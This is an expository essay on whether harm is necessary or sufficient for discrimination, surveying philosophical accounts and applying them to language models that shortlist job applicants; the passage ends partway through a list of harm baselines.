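# Whether Harm Is Necessary and Sufficient for Discrimination, and What the Answer Means for Evaluating Language Technology

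## The claim and the terms it uses

Discrimination, in its plainest sense, is treating someone worse because of a trait such as race, sex, age or religion. Most states have laws against it. It often does harm, as when people lose jobs, homes or school places because of it. Philosophers came to the subject late, and much of their work on what discrimination is and why it is wrong dates from the past two decades. One question in that work is whether an act must harm someone, in the sense of leaving them worse off, to count as discrimination, or as wrongful discrimination. Another is whether such harm is enough.

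Language technology is the branch of computing that builds software to process and produce human language. Researchers who test such software for discrimination tend to describe what they are looking for as harm. After reviewing a sample of the field's papers, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) conclude in *Moving beyond harm* that "harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination", and they propose injustice as the central notion instead. They still count harm among the central reasons why discrimination is wrong, but not as the only one.

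The claim is short, but it packs together several claims that need different arguments.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, because many places have both but no people. A heavy downpour is sufficient to wet an uncovered street but not necessary, because a burst pipe can also wet it. By the traditional definition, being born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

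One case of discrimination without harm is enough to show that harm is not necessary for discrimination, and one case of harm without discrimination is enough to show that it is not sufficient. Philosophers in this debate spend so much time on odd, invented cases because even a rare counterexample refutes a claim about all cases.

For the same reason, harm could be neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination and still be its usual effect, a large part of what is wrong with it, and decent evidence that it has occurred. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, since some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers never do. It is still the main cause of lung cancer, and knowing that a patient smokes is useful to a doctor.

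### Two senses of "discrimination"

*Discrimination*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the subject (Sangiuliano 2026), starts from a generic definition with three parts: something is discriminatory against a person if it (1) disadvantages her (2) because of (3) some trait she has. The standard example is an employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women. The definition does not include wrongness. The firing is surely wrong, but showing that takes a further argument, and we can sensibly ask whether some other act that fits the definition might be permissible. Philosophers call this the descriptive, or non-moralised, sense of "discrimination".

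In politics and law, "discrimination" usually has a moralised sense. Andrew Altman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Discrimination* entry, says that an act is discrimination in this sense only if it *wrongfully* puts people at a relative disadvantage because they belong to a socially important group. He adds that the act must be wrong at least partly because of that link to the group. An employer who promises a woman a job and then breaks the promise for reasons unrelated to her sex wrongs her and leaves her worse off, but does not discriminate against her. "Discrimination is wrong" is a tautology in the moralised sense, but in the descriptive sense it is a substantive moral judgment that could be false of some cases.

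Schulz and colleagues use the moralised sense, defining discrimination as treating people differently "in a way that is morally wrong". Under this definition, any harm that wrongs nobody is enough to show that harm is not sufficient for discrimination. Showing that harm is not necessary is harder than it would be in the descriptive sense, because the counterexample must be wrong as well as harmless. In the descriptive sense, any harmless case of worse treatment would be enough.

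Some definitions fall between the descriptive and moral senses. Sangiuliano reports that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination so that fitting the definition is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, prefers to separate the two senses strictly. Someone who narrows the definition to exclude every acceptable act may build in moral judgments without examining them. That seems a good reason to keep the senses separate, so below, "discrimination" alone has the descriptive sense, and "wrongful discrimination" means discrimination that is morally wrong.

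"Wrong" also has two senses. An act is wrong *pro tanto*, or in one respect, when something about it counts as a wrong, even if other considerations outweigh that. It is wrong all things considered when one ought not to do it after weighing everything. Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, illustrate the difference with affirmative action, meaning policies that favour members of disadvantaged groups. Such a policy may disadvantage a man who never personally gained from the advantages that men enjoy. They think the policy is unfair to him, but may be right overall if it spreads opportunities more fairly between men and women. If a well-off candidate did profit from unfair conditions, however, taking that advantage away harms him but may not wrong him in any respect. When philosophers argue over whether harmless discrimination can be wrong, they usually mean wrong in one respect,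 which is easier to show.

### Four questions

These distinctions divide the claim about harm into four questions. The first two are about what discrimination is, and the last two are about what makes it wrong.

1. Does an act have to harm someone in order to be discrimination?
2. Is an act discrimination whenever it harms someone?
3. Does discrimination have to harm someone in order to be wrong?
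4. Is discrimination wrong whenever it harms someone?

Some harms are not discrimination. Schulz and colleagues mention a coconut that falls on someone's head. That example involves no discrimination, so it can't help decide whether harmful discrimination is always wrong. A counterexample would need to be an act of discrimination that harms somebody but wrongs nobody. The case of a well-off candidate who loses an unfair advantage may be one.

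Whether all discrimination harms someone depends heavily on what counts as harm. Discrimination involves a disadvantage by definition, so if every disadvantage is a harm, all discrimination is trivially harmful, whether or not it is wrongful. If some disadvantages are harmless, some discrimination may be harmless too, but it does not follow that harmless discrimination can be wrong. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether it can be.

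### Harm and wrong

Schulz and colleagues take the distinction between harming and wronging from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) explain the distinction and criticize research on algorithmic harm for overlooking it. Most articles in that field do not define harm, and even those that use Feinberg's definition omit the distinction. Feinberg defines harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest", where a person has an interest in anything whose condition leaves her better or worse off. To wrong her is to treat her unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible.

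Many harms are not wrongs. If someone attacks a stranger without provocation and the stranger injures him in response, the attacker is harmed but not wronged. Diberardino and colleagues add the example of an automated system that a company uses to decide on layoffs. If the system selects an employee on justified grounds, the layoff may harm her badly without wronging her.

Wrongs that are not harms are harder to find. Diberardino and colleagues adapt an example from John Banja, a writer on disability policy, in which a job seeker applies to two companies. The first uses a hiring algorithm that unjustly rejects the application because the applicant belongs to a protected class. The second offers a job, which the applicant gladly accepts. The applicant disliked the first company and would have turned down an offer from it. Diberardino and colleagues conclude that the first company's algorithm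 wrongs the applicant without necessarily doing any harm. Feinberg wrote of "rare nonharmful wrongs and common nonwrongful harms".

The distinction between harm and wrong affects what people owe each other. Someone who has been wronged has a claim against whoever wronged them, but someone who has been harmed is not always entitled to repair. Diberardino and colleagues worry that researchers who study algorithms understate the duties of companies and regulators by speaking only of harm.

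In this report, "harm" means a setback to someone's well-being, whatever its cause. Citing Feinberg for this meaning can mislead, because he also uses a narrower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that when Feinberg discusses what the criminal law may prohibit, he counts a setback as a harm only if it results from wrongful conduct. In that sense, a player who loses a professional tennis competition is not harmed, and neither is a trader who goes out of business because a rival has a better product. Diberardino and colleagues find that some writers on AI also define harm this way. Under the narrower definition every harm involves a wrong, so the argument that harm is not sufficient for discrimination because some harms are not wrongs fails. That argument needs the broader meaning. What to measure the setback against is a separate dispute.

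### When discrimination is wrong, why, and how wrong

Slavny and Parr expect any theory of wrongful discrimination to answer three questions: when discrimination is wrong (the conditions question), what makes it wrong (the explanation question), and what makes it worse (the degree question).

Slavny and Parr go on to criticise the harm-based account, whose most sophisticated version Lippert-Rasmussen developed in *Born Free and Equal* (2014). In the form they find most attractive, discrimination is wrong only if it is harmful, though harm may not be enough to make it wrong. When discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm. More harm makes it worse, and other factors may too, such as how badly off the victim already was.

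These answers are independent of each other. Slavny and Parr remark that every wrongful act takes place somewhere in space and time, but its location does not explain why it is wrong. So even if every case of wrongful discrimination involved harm, one would still have to show that the harm is what made it wrong. Someone who denies that harm is necessary can also accept that it makes discrimination worse. Slavny and Parr take this position, holding that both harm and the discriminator's reasons for acting matter.

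### Terms from language technology

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It then produces an answer, word by word, to almost any written request, including a request to summarise a CV or rank a set of CVs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare systems or track one system over time. In their review, Schulz and colleagues discuss BBNLI, a benchmark that covers sixteen stereotypes in three domains. They criticize the paper that presents it for calling the stereotypes harmful without explaining what is wrong with stereotyping.

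A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, or how well it works for them. If a system shortlists 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female ones, the gap of ten percentage points is a simple fairness metric. Other metrics compare error rates, and the same system can look fair by one metric and unfair by another.

An audit is a planned test of how a system behaves. The auditor often submits pairs of inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and checks whether the results differ.

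### A model that shortlists job applications

Hiring is a convenient and current case for trying out the distinctions. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) describes a suit against Workday, whose human-resources platform many employers use. The plaintiffs claim that Workday's AI tools discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants. A hearing on whether the suit can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

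In a simpler, invented case, an employer asks a language model to read 200 applications for one job and pick ten people to interview. The model leaves out Leila, whose name marks her as a member of an ethnic minority. It may do so because of her name, so that the same application under another name would have made the list, or because ten other applicants have more relevant experience. In either case, Leila may have needed the job and would have got it if interviewed, or she may have already accepted a better one, so that she would have declined the interview and never learns what the model did.

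| | The model rejects Leila because of her name | The model rejects Leila because ten others have more experience |
|---|---|---|
| She needed the job | Harm and discrimination: she stays out of work because of her name | Harm without discrimination: she stays out of work, and her name played no part |
| She had already taken a better job | Discrimination without harm, if harm means being worse off overall | Neither harm nor discrimination |

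Leila needs the job but loses out to more experienced applicants. This harms her, but nobody discriminates against her, and probably nobody wrongs her either. If the employer had promised an interview to all its former trainees, including Leila, then rejecting her without one would both harm and wrong her, but it still would not be discrimination. So even wrongful harm is not sufficient for discrimination.

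The disputed case is the one where the model rejects her for her name and she is no worse off. Diberardino and colleagues would say that the rejection wrongs her, just as they say their job seeker was wronged. A defender of the harm-based account could reply that she was harmed, because she lost a fair chance of an interview, whatever happened afterwards. On that view the case belongs in the row above, and no act of discrimination could belong in this one. Or the defender could accept that she was not harmed and deny that the rejection was wrong.

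The table also separates cases that an employer could easily confuse. In both cases where Leila needed the job, the record shows one rejected applicant who is still out of work. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have done with a different name on the application.

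## What discrimination is, and why harm alone does not amount to it

By the generic definition, to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage her because of a trait she has. A disadvantage is at least similar to a harm. The other two parts of the definition, the trait and the "because", are mainly what distinguish discrimination from other ways people end up worse off. Philosophers disagree about how to define both.

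### Lippert-Rasmussen's definition

Many of them start from a definition that Lippert-Rasmussen developed. Thomsen (2015), in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, gives a simplified version with three clauses. The original also restricts which traits count and, as Sangiuliano reports, has a clause about how common such acts are. Put together, X discriminates against Y if and only if:

1. X treats Y differently from how X treats, or would treat, someone else, Z.
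2. This treatment is disadvantageous to Y.
3. X treats Y this way because Y has a trait, P, that Z lacks, or because X believes so.
4. People with P form a socially salient group, roughly one whose membership matters in many areas of social life.
5. The act belongs to a widespread pattern of such acts, and this makes it harmful or disrespectful.

The words "would treat" in clause 1 cover cases where there is nobody to compare Y with. John Gardner (2018), in *Discrimination: The Good, the Bad, and the Wrongful*, imagines that Robinson Crusoe refuses to work with Friday, the only other person on the island, because Friday is black. There is no white islander for Crusoe to treat better, but he would have worked with one, which is enough to satisfy the clause. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has similar wording.

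The disadvantage in clause 2 can be limited to one area of life. Thomsen's main example is a mogul who buys a factory, fires all the women and replaces them with men. Thomsen thinks the mogul discriminates against the women with respect to their factory jobs, even if another company immediately hires them all on better terms.

Clause 3 allows for mistakes, so an employer who fires someone he wrongly takes to be a woman commits sex discrimination. The trait also need not be the victim's own. In one of Sangiuliano's examples, an employer commits racial discrimination by firing a white employee for being married to a Black person.

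Clause 5 is the only clause that mentions harm. Either harm or disrespect can satisfy it, and the harm comes from the pattern of acts rather than from the single act. Lippert-Rasmussen includes the clause so that acts that fit the definition will usually be wrong. But even someone who accepts all five clauses cannot infer discrimination from harm alone, because harm does not establish that the person has the relevant trait or was treated that way because of it.

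### Two readings of "because"

On one reading of clause 3, which Gardner defends, X acts because of a trait if the trait is among X's reasons for acting. He locates discrimination "in the 'why' rather than the 'how' of the treatment", so even an extra day off can be discriminatory if the employer gives it for the wrong reason. Since people have reasons only for what they do intentionally, a driver who hits a Norwegian's car by accident cannot have discriminated against Norwegians. But an agent need not intend to discriminate. Someone who refuses to talk to a man because the man is a Sikh discriminates against him, even without having a concept of discrimination.

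The trait also does not have to be the only reason, or the main one. Sangiuliano describes an employer who wants to be fully staffed at all times and fires a woman because women of her age often take time off after a pregnancy. Staffing is his main concern, but her sex is still one of his reasons. He need not dislike women to discriminate against them, and could even believe that they are morally superior to men.

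Implicit bias is a harder case for the reasons reading. An employer may sincerely reject prejudice but react worse to women without noticing it, and their sex does not seem to be among his reasons. Eidelson replies that their sex can be one of his reasons without his knowing it. This reply puts conscious and unconscious discrimination in one category, although people seem more responsible for the conscious kind.

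Alternatively, "because" can be read causally, so that X treats Y worse because of a trait if the trait explains the treatment, whatever X was thinking. The usual check is the but-for test, in which we ask whether X would still have treated Y that way if she had lacked the trait and everything else had been the same. For example, we might ask whether Leila would have made the shortlist under another name. The test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have led to the same result anyway, a familiar problem for theories of causation of this kind. Gardner also uses the test, but only to find out what someone's reasons were.

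Eidelson objects that the chain of causes goes back too far. Suppose a landlord turns away a tenant because of her religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs. Her grandparents' teaching helps explain why she was turned away, but it would be strange to say that the landlord rejected her because of that teaching.

In 2025, the philosopher Lily Hu raised a more serious problem: the test may be circular. Sangiuliano explains it with an employer who fires a woman for rejecting his sexual advances. To apply the but-for test, we imagine her as a man and keep everything else the same, but the result depends on what we count as everything else. If we keep the employer's attraction to the employee, he makes the same advances to the imagined man, gets the same refusal and fires him too, so the employee's sex made no difference. If we instead keep the fact that he is attracted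 only to women, he never makes the advances or fires anyone, which means that her sex did matter. To choose between these comparisons, we must already know whether disadvantaging someone out of sexual attraction to them is disadvantaging them because of their sex, which is what we were using the test to find out.

The same problem arises outside harassment. Suppose a gym expels a man for using the women's showers. A woman who used the women's showers would have stayed a member, but a woman who used the men's showers would not. Which woman is the right comparison depends on what we think is wrong, if anything, with separate showers. So the but-for test seems useful for applying a view of what sex discrimination is, but we have to get that view from somewhere else. In many cases, such as the mogul's, everyone agrees on the comparison, so this difficulty doesn't matter.

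The choice of reading matters in practice for software, because a language model probably does not have reasons in the sense that an employer does. Anyone who keeps to the reasons reading must either credit the model with reasons or look for the discriminator among the people who built or used it. The causal reading requires only that Leila's name changed the output. Hu's objection still applies, because someone has to decide what else may change along with the name.

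### Which traits count

If any trait can be a basis for discrimination, people can discriminate on very odd grounds. Lippert-Rasmussen's example is a group of former high-school sports stars from Omaha whose home county has an "s" in its name. Richard Arneson imagines discrimination against people born in pink hospitals. On this view, a university that rejects applicants with poor grades also discriminates against them, though few would object.

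Counting only traits that are irrelevant to what the agent is trying to do would narrow this down, but it would include some decisions that aren't discrimination and exclude some that are. Under this test, a restaurant owner who wants to make money discriminates by turning away Scorpios, because star signs don't matter to that goal, but not by turning away people who can't pay. But an employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin decides on irrelevant grounds and discriminates against nobody. And if a restaurant's customers are racists, the race of its waiters is relevant to its profits, but refusing to hire Black waiters would still be discrimination.

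Many philosophers therefore hold that discrimination must involve a socially salient trait, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry treats this requirement as standard. Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people treat one another across many social contexts. Groups defined by race, sex or religion easily meet this definition, unlike those defined by star sign. In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), he distinguishes generic discrimination, which is merely differentiating and is not wrongful, from group discrimination, which is differentiating between people because they belong to different socially salient groups and is often wrongful.

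Cossette-Lefebvre (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, sets out Lippert-Rasmussen's reasons for requiring that discrimination involve a socially salient group. Almost everyone who complains of discrimination does so on behalf of such a group, such as women, elderly people or an ethnic minority. The requirement also explains why we hesitate to call it discrimination when an employer prefers applicants with green eyes. People with brown eyes can't change their eye color, but other employers don't share the preference, so it is unlikely to harm them seriously. This second reason makes harm relevant again, since salience matters partly because many people acting on the same trait can do a lot of damage together.

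The requirement also has drawbacks. Cossette-Lefebvre takes a counterexample from the legal scholar Oran Doyle. Some states criminalised anal sex and recognised only opposite-sex couples before anyone thought of gay men as a social group. These laws may even have prevented gay men from seeing themselves as one. If discrimination requires a group that is already salient, the laws' very effectiveness means that they did not discriminate against gay men. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that they were deeply unfair without being discriminatory, but that seems a serious drawback for a requirement meant to exclude groups such as people with green eyes. Thomsen drops the requirement.

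A stricter proposal counts only traits of disadvantaged groups. This rules out discrimination against men, which the salience condition allows because "male" is as salient a trait as "female". The stricter view matches how many people use the word "discrimination", but it also has awkward results. Low intelligence is associated with poverty, so the view implies that a university discriminates when it selects for intelligence, which does not seem to be discrimination in the relevant sense.

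### A coconut, a punishment and a lottery

Schulz and colleagues support the claim that harm is not sufficient for discrimination with the examples of a person hit by a falling coconut and a person punished for breaking the law. Both people are harmed, but it is at least unclear whether anyone has been wronged.

The coconut example shows that harm is not sufficient for discrimination, because nobody treated the victim in any way and the coconut would have hit anyone who stood there. It is an easy case, though, since hardly anyone would have thought such an accident was discrimination.

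Punishment deliberately makes someone worse off. If the sentence is fair, the offender has no complaint, so harm is not sufficient for wrong. Under the moralised definition that Schulz and colleagues use, harm is therefore not sufficient for discrimination either. Under a descriptive definition, the fairness of the sentence does not determine whether the punishment is discriminatory.

In the descriptive sense, whether a punishment is discriminatory depends on why the court imposed it. Suppose two burglars with the same record commit the same crime, and a judge sentences one to a year in prison and the other to two. If the second burglar gets the extra year because he is Black, that is discrimination. If he gets it because the judge had a toothache, it is not discrimination, though the extra year is just as long and undeserved. As with the employer's broken promise to Leila, a wrongful harm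 is not discrimination without the link to a trait.

The example has another weakness. Courts punish people for having broken the law, which is a kind of trait, and Gardner includes being an ex-offender among the properties for which people might discriminate. If any trait counts, fair punishment is a widely accepted form of discrimination against offenders rather than an example of harm without discrimination. Requiring the trait to be socially salient might rule this out, but being an ex-offender may itself be socially salient, since people treat ex-offenders differently in many areas of life.

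In a cleaner example from Thomsen, another financier buys a factory where half the workers are men and half are women. He decides to fire half of them and chooses who goes by lottery. By coincidence, the lottery picks all the women. They are as badly off as the women the mogul fired. We can even suppose that the mogul hid his motives by staging a fake lottery, so that the women he fired felt no more insulted than these. Yet only the mogul discriminated against women, because sex played no part in whom the second financier fired.

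### Unequal harm to a group

The lottery also counts against the stronger claim that harm is sufficient for discrimination when it falls more heavily on one group. But the lottery was a single coincidence. If a rule kept women out year after year, many legal systems would call it discrimination, even if nobody had women in mind when they made it.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2014), in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, traces the legal idea of indirect discrimination to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school education and a satisfactory score on an aptitude test. It applied the same requirements to everyone, but Black applicants, who had gone to segregated schools, failed to meet them far more often. The court ruled against the company because workers did not need either qualification to do the jobs well. In Lippert-Rasmussen's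 view, the court largely reversed this ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), but by then the idea had spread to European law.

Sangiuliano's example is an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. In Thomsen's version, which he takes from the philosopher Lena Halldenius, a mogul installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 centimetres tall can use. Thomsen assumes average heights of 180 centimetres for men and 165 for women, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, so about 24 per cent of men and 92 per cent of women are too short. If the workforce is half female, women will make up about 79 per cent of those who lose their jobs.

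On the reasons reading, this is not sex discrimination, because the employer's reason is height. On the causal reading it can be, since being a woman helps to explain why someone is under the limit. However, the but-for test runs into Hu's problem again. A woman of 5 feet 4 would still lose her job if she were a man of the same height, but she would probably keep it if her height changed with her sex. It is also unclear what to say about a tall woman who keeps her job and a short man who loses his.

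Gardner argues that the employer directly discriminates against short people, and that "indirect sex discrimination" is lawyers' shorthand for direct discrimination on some other ground that is statistically linked to sex. His account preserves the reasons reading. It also implies that unequal harm to women is not enough for discrimination, because someone must also have sorted people by some property.

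It is less clear that this covers every case. Thomsen describes hospitals that assign doctors to patients by competence and availability, without regard to sex. Some members of religious minorities can't accept intimate treatment from a doctor of the opposite sex, so they refuse it or feel shamed by it. The hospitals treat all patients alike, without sorting them by any property correlated with religion, but the same treatment is worse for some. Thomsen therefore defines indirect discrimination as equal treatment that is disadvantageous to people because of their group membership.

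Even in law, unequal harm is not sufficient. Under Britain's Equality Act, an employer can defend a rule by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". If firefighters need to be 5 feet 10 to do their work safely, a fire department may be able to keep the height rule. Some philosophers would say that such a rule does not discriminate, and others that it discriminates with good reason. The unequal effect comes close to being sufficient only on the second view, and only for discrimination in the descriptive sense.

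Eidelson thinks even this is too broad. As Cossette-Lefebvre reports, Eidelson's own definition requires that the agent regard the victim differently with respect to the trait, and that this help to explain the worse treatment. He argues that if any causal link were enough, far too much would count as discrimination. For example, if a state did not increase its funding for middle schools, and children from marginalised groups lost more by this than others did, the state's inaction would count as discrimination against them. Eidelson also thinks the causal view misses what most people consider central to discrimination, which is treatment that comes from hatred or a similar attitude.

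Eidelson sorts the cases that lawyers call indirect discrimination into two kinds. Some are really direct discrimination, as when Southern US states used literacy tests that were neutral on their face to stop African Americans from voting. The same may hold when lawmakers give too little weight to a group's interests, which he illustrates with Anatole France's joke about the majestic equality of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The rest, he says, are unfair distributions between groups. They may be unjust, and he sees good reasons for the law to prohibit some of them, but he does not count them as discrimination.

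The school-funding objection is more effective against the view that unequal harm is sufficient for discrimination than against the view that the harm must also be unjustified. If the state could easily have paid for the schools and knew which children would suffer, calling its inaction discriminatory no longer sounds absurd. The dispute with Eidelson is then largely about whether to use the word "discrimination", since he can agree that the children have suffered an injustice.

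### Compounding past injustice

Cossette-Lefebvre thinks the disagreement is about more than the word "discrimination", and he illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. A paper company once reserved its better jobs for white workers. When the law forced it to open all jobs to everyone, it kept a rule that gave each vacancy to the candidate with the most seniority in that type of job. Black workers had no seniority in the good jobs because the company had never let them in, so white workers kept getting them. The rule was neutral, nobody needed to be biased to apply it, and everyone might have accepted it as fair before desegregation. On Eidelson's view, the company then maintained an unfair distribution but did not discriminate. Cossette-Lefebvre finds that implausible because the rule prolonged the effects of segregation.

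Hellman argues that such rules are wrong because they compound injustice. Suppose an employer decides whom to fire by level of education, and members of a minority have less education because schools discriminated against them. The employer did not commit the earlier wrong, but by relying on its results he makes it worse and becomes implicated in it. If this is right, the size of the gap between the groups does not determine whether a rule is wrong in this way, because an equally large gap could have come about innocently.

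Lippert-Rasmussen similarly defines indirect discrimination so that it must be suitably related to past or present direct discrimination against the same group. To support this, he imagines a society with no history of sexism that gives people numbers at random and treats those with even numbers worse. By chance, most of the even numbers go to women. Women do worse as a group, but he does not think anyone discriminates against them, even indirectly. Doyle's example of the laws against gay men is a problem for this requirement too, if those laws came before any direct discrimination. Eidelson mentions an alternative that drops the history and requires only that the group be among the worst off.

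Even if a rule does discriminate indirectly, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that this makes it unjust, and his 2014 article gives three reasons. The first is that people usually complain about a disadvantage in one area, while justice may concern how people fare overall. He imagines humanities faculties whose language tests keep out many immigrants, who study law, medicine and engineering instead and end up better off than everyone else. Although the tests disadvantaged them in one respect, it is hard to see an injustice to them. But if only overall disadvantage counted, many familiar complaints, such as those about how few professors are women, would need a different basis.

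His second doubt is about averages. Suppose a rule lowers women's average income by costing the richest women a lot and helping the poorest a little. The rule disadvantages women on average, but it may make things more just if we look at how individuals fare.

The third is the levelling-down objection to strict equality. If inequality between groups is unjust in itself, then making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone would be an improvement in one respect, which many people find hard to accept. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes in *Why 'Indirect Discrimination' Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept* (2022) that the concept is useful in law but may not pick out a distinct kind of moral wrong.

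### Algorithms and proxies

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination by automated decision systems is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm. Of the views discussed, his comes closest to treating unequal harm as sufficient, but harm is only one of the four conditions in his definition. The system must also treat minority and majority people equally in a formal sense, the treatment must disadvantage minority people, and the effects must differ because those people are in the minority. The lottery would fail the last condition however much harm it did.

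For Thomsen, a system directly treats groups differently if it uses group membership as a variable, as when a program raises its estimate of a house's value if the seller is male. A system does so indirectly if it uses a variable that correlates with membership. For example, a program that predicts basketball skill from height will tend to give men higher scores, and may be accurate. In other cases the correlation is misleading. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they record more crime there, and a program that learns from their records will overestimate how dangerous the residents are. Such systems may use hundreds or thousands of variables, so their developers may not notice which ones stand in for race or sex.

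This test suits programs with a fixed list of inputs, but a language model that reads applications receives the whole text. A name, a women's football team or a gap for parental leave may indicate the applicant's sex, so removing the word "female" from a CV leaves most of that information in place.

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. Lippert-Rasmussen counts choosing a proxy in order to exclude a group as direct discrimination, such as when an employer requires a height of 1.85 metres to avoid hiring women. When a rule has a real purpose and happens to exclude more women than men, it is at most indirect discrimination. Algorithms produce cases that are harder to classify. Sangiuliano describes the extreme case of a perfect proxy, in a world where every woman is under 5 feet 10 and every man is over it. A height rule there has the same results as a rule against women, even if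 nobody who uses it is thinking about sex.

Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that some discrimination by proxy belongs to a third category, which they call non-direct discrimination. They think this category covers important types of algorithmic discrimination and some cases of implicit bias. They regard these as clear cases of discrimination and think the only difficulty is saying which kind.

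Whether discrimination is direct or indirect can matter a great deal in court. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defendant in the European Union can often justify indirect discrimination by showing a good reason for the practice, but generally has no such defence for direct discrimination. The paper considers when a proxy is so closely tied to a protected trait that using it amounts to direct discrimination. If an employer's screening model relies on such a proxy, evidence that the model picks good workers may not help the employer.

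## What harm is, and whether every disadvantage is one

The definitions of discrimination discussed so far all include a disadvantage, but whether every disadvantage is a harm depends on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that too.

A theory of harm has to specify what Slavny and Parr, in *Harmless Discrimination*, call the currency and the measure of harm. The currency is the good that a harmed person ends up with less of, such as pleasant experiences or satisfied preferences. The measure determines how much less she has, and therefore what we should compare her situation with. Discrimination mostly raises problems for the measure.

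### The counterfactual comparative account

The usual approach compares what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a standard statement, on which an event e harms a person S overall if and only if S is better off in the closest possible world without e than she is as a result of e. The closest possible world without e is, roughly, how things would have gone if e had not happened and as little else as possible had changed. As a formula:

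H(e, S) = W(S, without e) − W(S, with e)

W is the person's well-being over her whole life. The event harms her by H if H is positive, benefits her if H is negative, and does neither if H is zero.

Suppose Leila needs a job and a language model leaves her off the shortlist because of her name. Her well-being is 60 with the rejection and would have been 75 without it, so the rejection harms her by 15. If she had already accepted a better job, her well-being might be 80 either way, so the harm would be zero. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure well-being this exactly, but often we only need to know whether the difference is above zero.

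The account is attractive partly because it allows that an event can harm someone who never finds out about it, or harm her by denying her something she never had, as when an employer turns down an applicant. It also fits the harm-based account of discrimination, since Lippert-Rasmussen compares how people fare with how they would have fared "in some suitable alternative situation" without the discrimination, though "suitable" leaves the baseline open.

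In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh calls counterfactual accounts dominant. He thinks the many objections based on special cases have limited force, and he offers a more general one. The cases below are also special, but even a special case can refute the claim that all wrongful discrimination is harmful.

### When something worse was coming

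The best-known case, which Slavny and Parr call Nazi University, comes from Lippert-Rasmussen himself. The head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotions, and this forces the man to emigrate to the United States. He ends up much better off there than if he had stayed.

If his well-being is 80 in America and would have been 10 in Germany, the harm is 10 − 80 = −70, so the head benefited him greatly. If discrimination is wrong only when it harms its victim, then the head did not wrong him, which hardly anyone believes.

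The philosopher Katharina Berndt Rasmussen describes a similar case in which Sasha, a Jewish applicant in Nazi Germany, is rejected and the rejection prevents something worse. Philosophers call these pre-emption cases, because one event prevents another that would have taken its place. They also cause problems for the counterfactual account well outside discrimination. If a thug breaks a man's arm, and would otherwise have broken both, the account implies that breaking his arm benefited him.

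Years later, the lecturer might well call losing his post the best thing that ever happened to him, and the counterfactual account of harm is meant to capture overall effects of that sort. This makes it easier to accept that losing the post didn't harm him overall. But it seems wrong to conclude that the head did nothing objectionable. The case may show a fault in the counterfactual account, or it may show that the account is right and that something other than harm made the head's act wrong.

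### When one rejection would have been enough

In Berndt Rasmussen's other case, two members of a hiring committee reject Elliot's application, one out of prejudice against disabled people and the other because he is hungry. Either rejection alone would have cost Elliot the job.

If the prejudiced member had not rejected Elliot, the hungry one still would have, so the prejudiced rejection made no difference and did no harm. By the same reasoning, the hungry member's rejection did no harm either, even though the two rejections are why Elliot lost the job. Sangiuliano gives a version with a better second reason, in which an employer fires a woman because of her sex, but a higher manager would have fired her anyway for giving trade secrets to a competitor.

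These are overdetermination cases, where more than one cause is sufficient for the result. One response is that the two rejections harm Elliot together, though neither does so alone, because Elliot would have got the job if neither had happened. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) argue in *Plural harm* that two developed versions of this idea, by Neil Feit and Magnus Jedenheim Edling, are fatally flawed. They also give general reasons to doubt that plural harm can solve the problem of either overdetermination or pre-emption.

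Even a successful theory of plural harm might not help much in defending the view that harm makes discrimination wrong. That view requires the prejudiced rejection itself to be harmful, but under the theory only the two rejections together harm Elliot, and one of them had nothing to do with disability.

### Three baselines

Lippert-Rasmussen considers three candidates for the "suitable alternative situation", which Slavny and Parr set out as follows:

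- The *Straightforward Account* is the formula above. It compares the victim's situation with how things would have gone without the discriminatory act.
- The *No-Discrimination Baseline* also removes any discrimination that other people would have committed afterwards.
- The *Ideal Baseline* goes further and supposes that, from the time of the act on, everyone else does only what is morally permissible.

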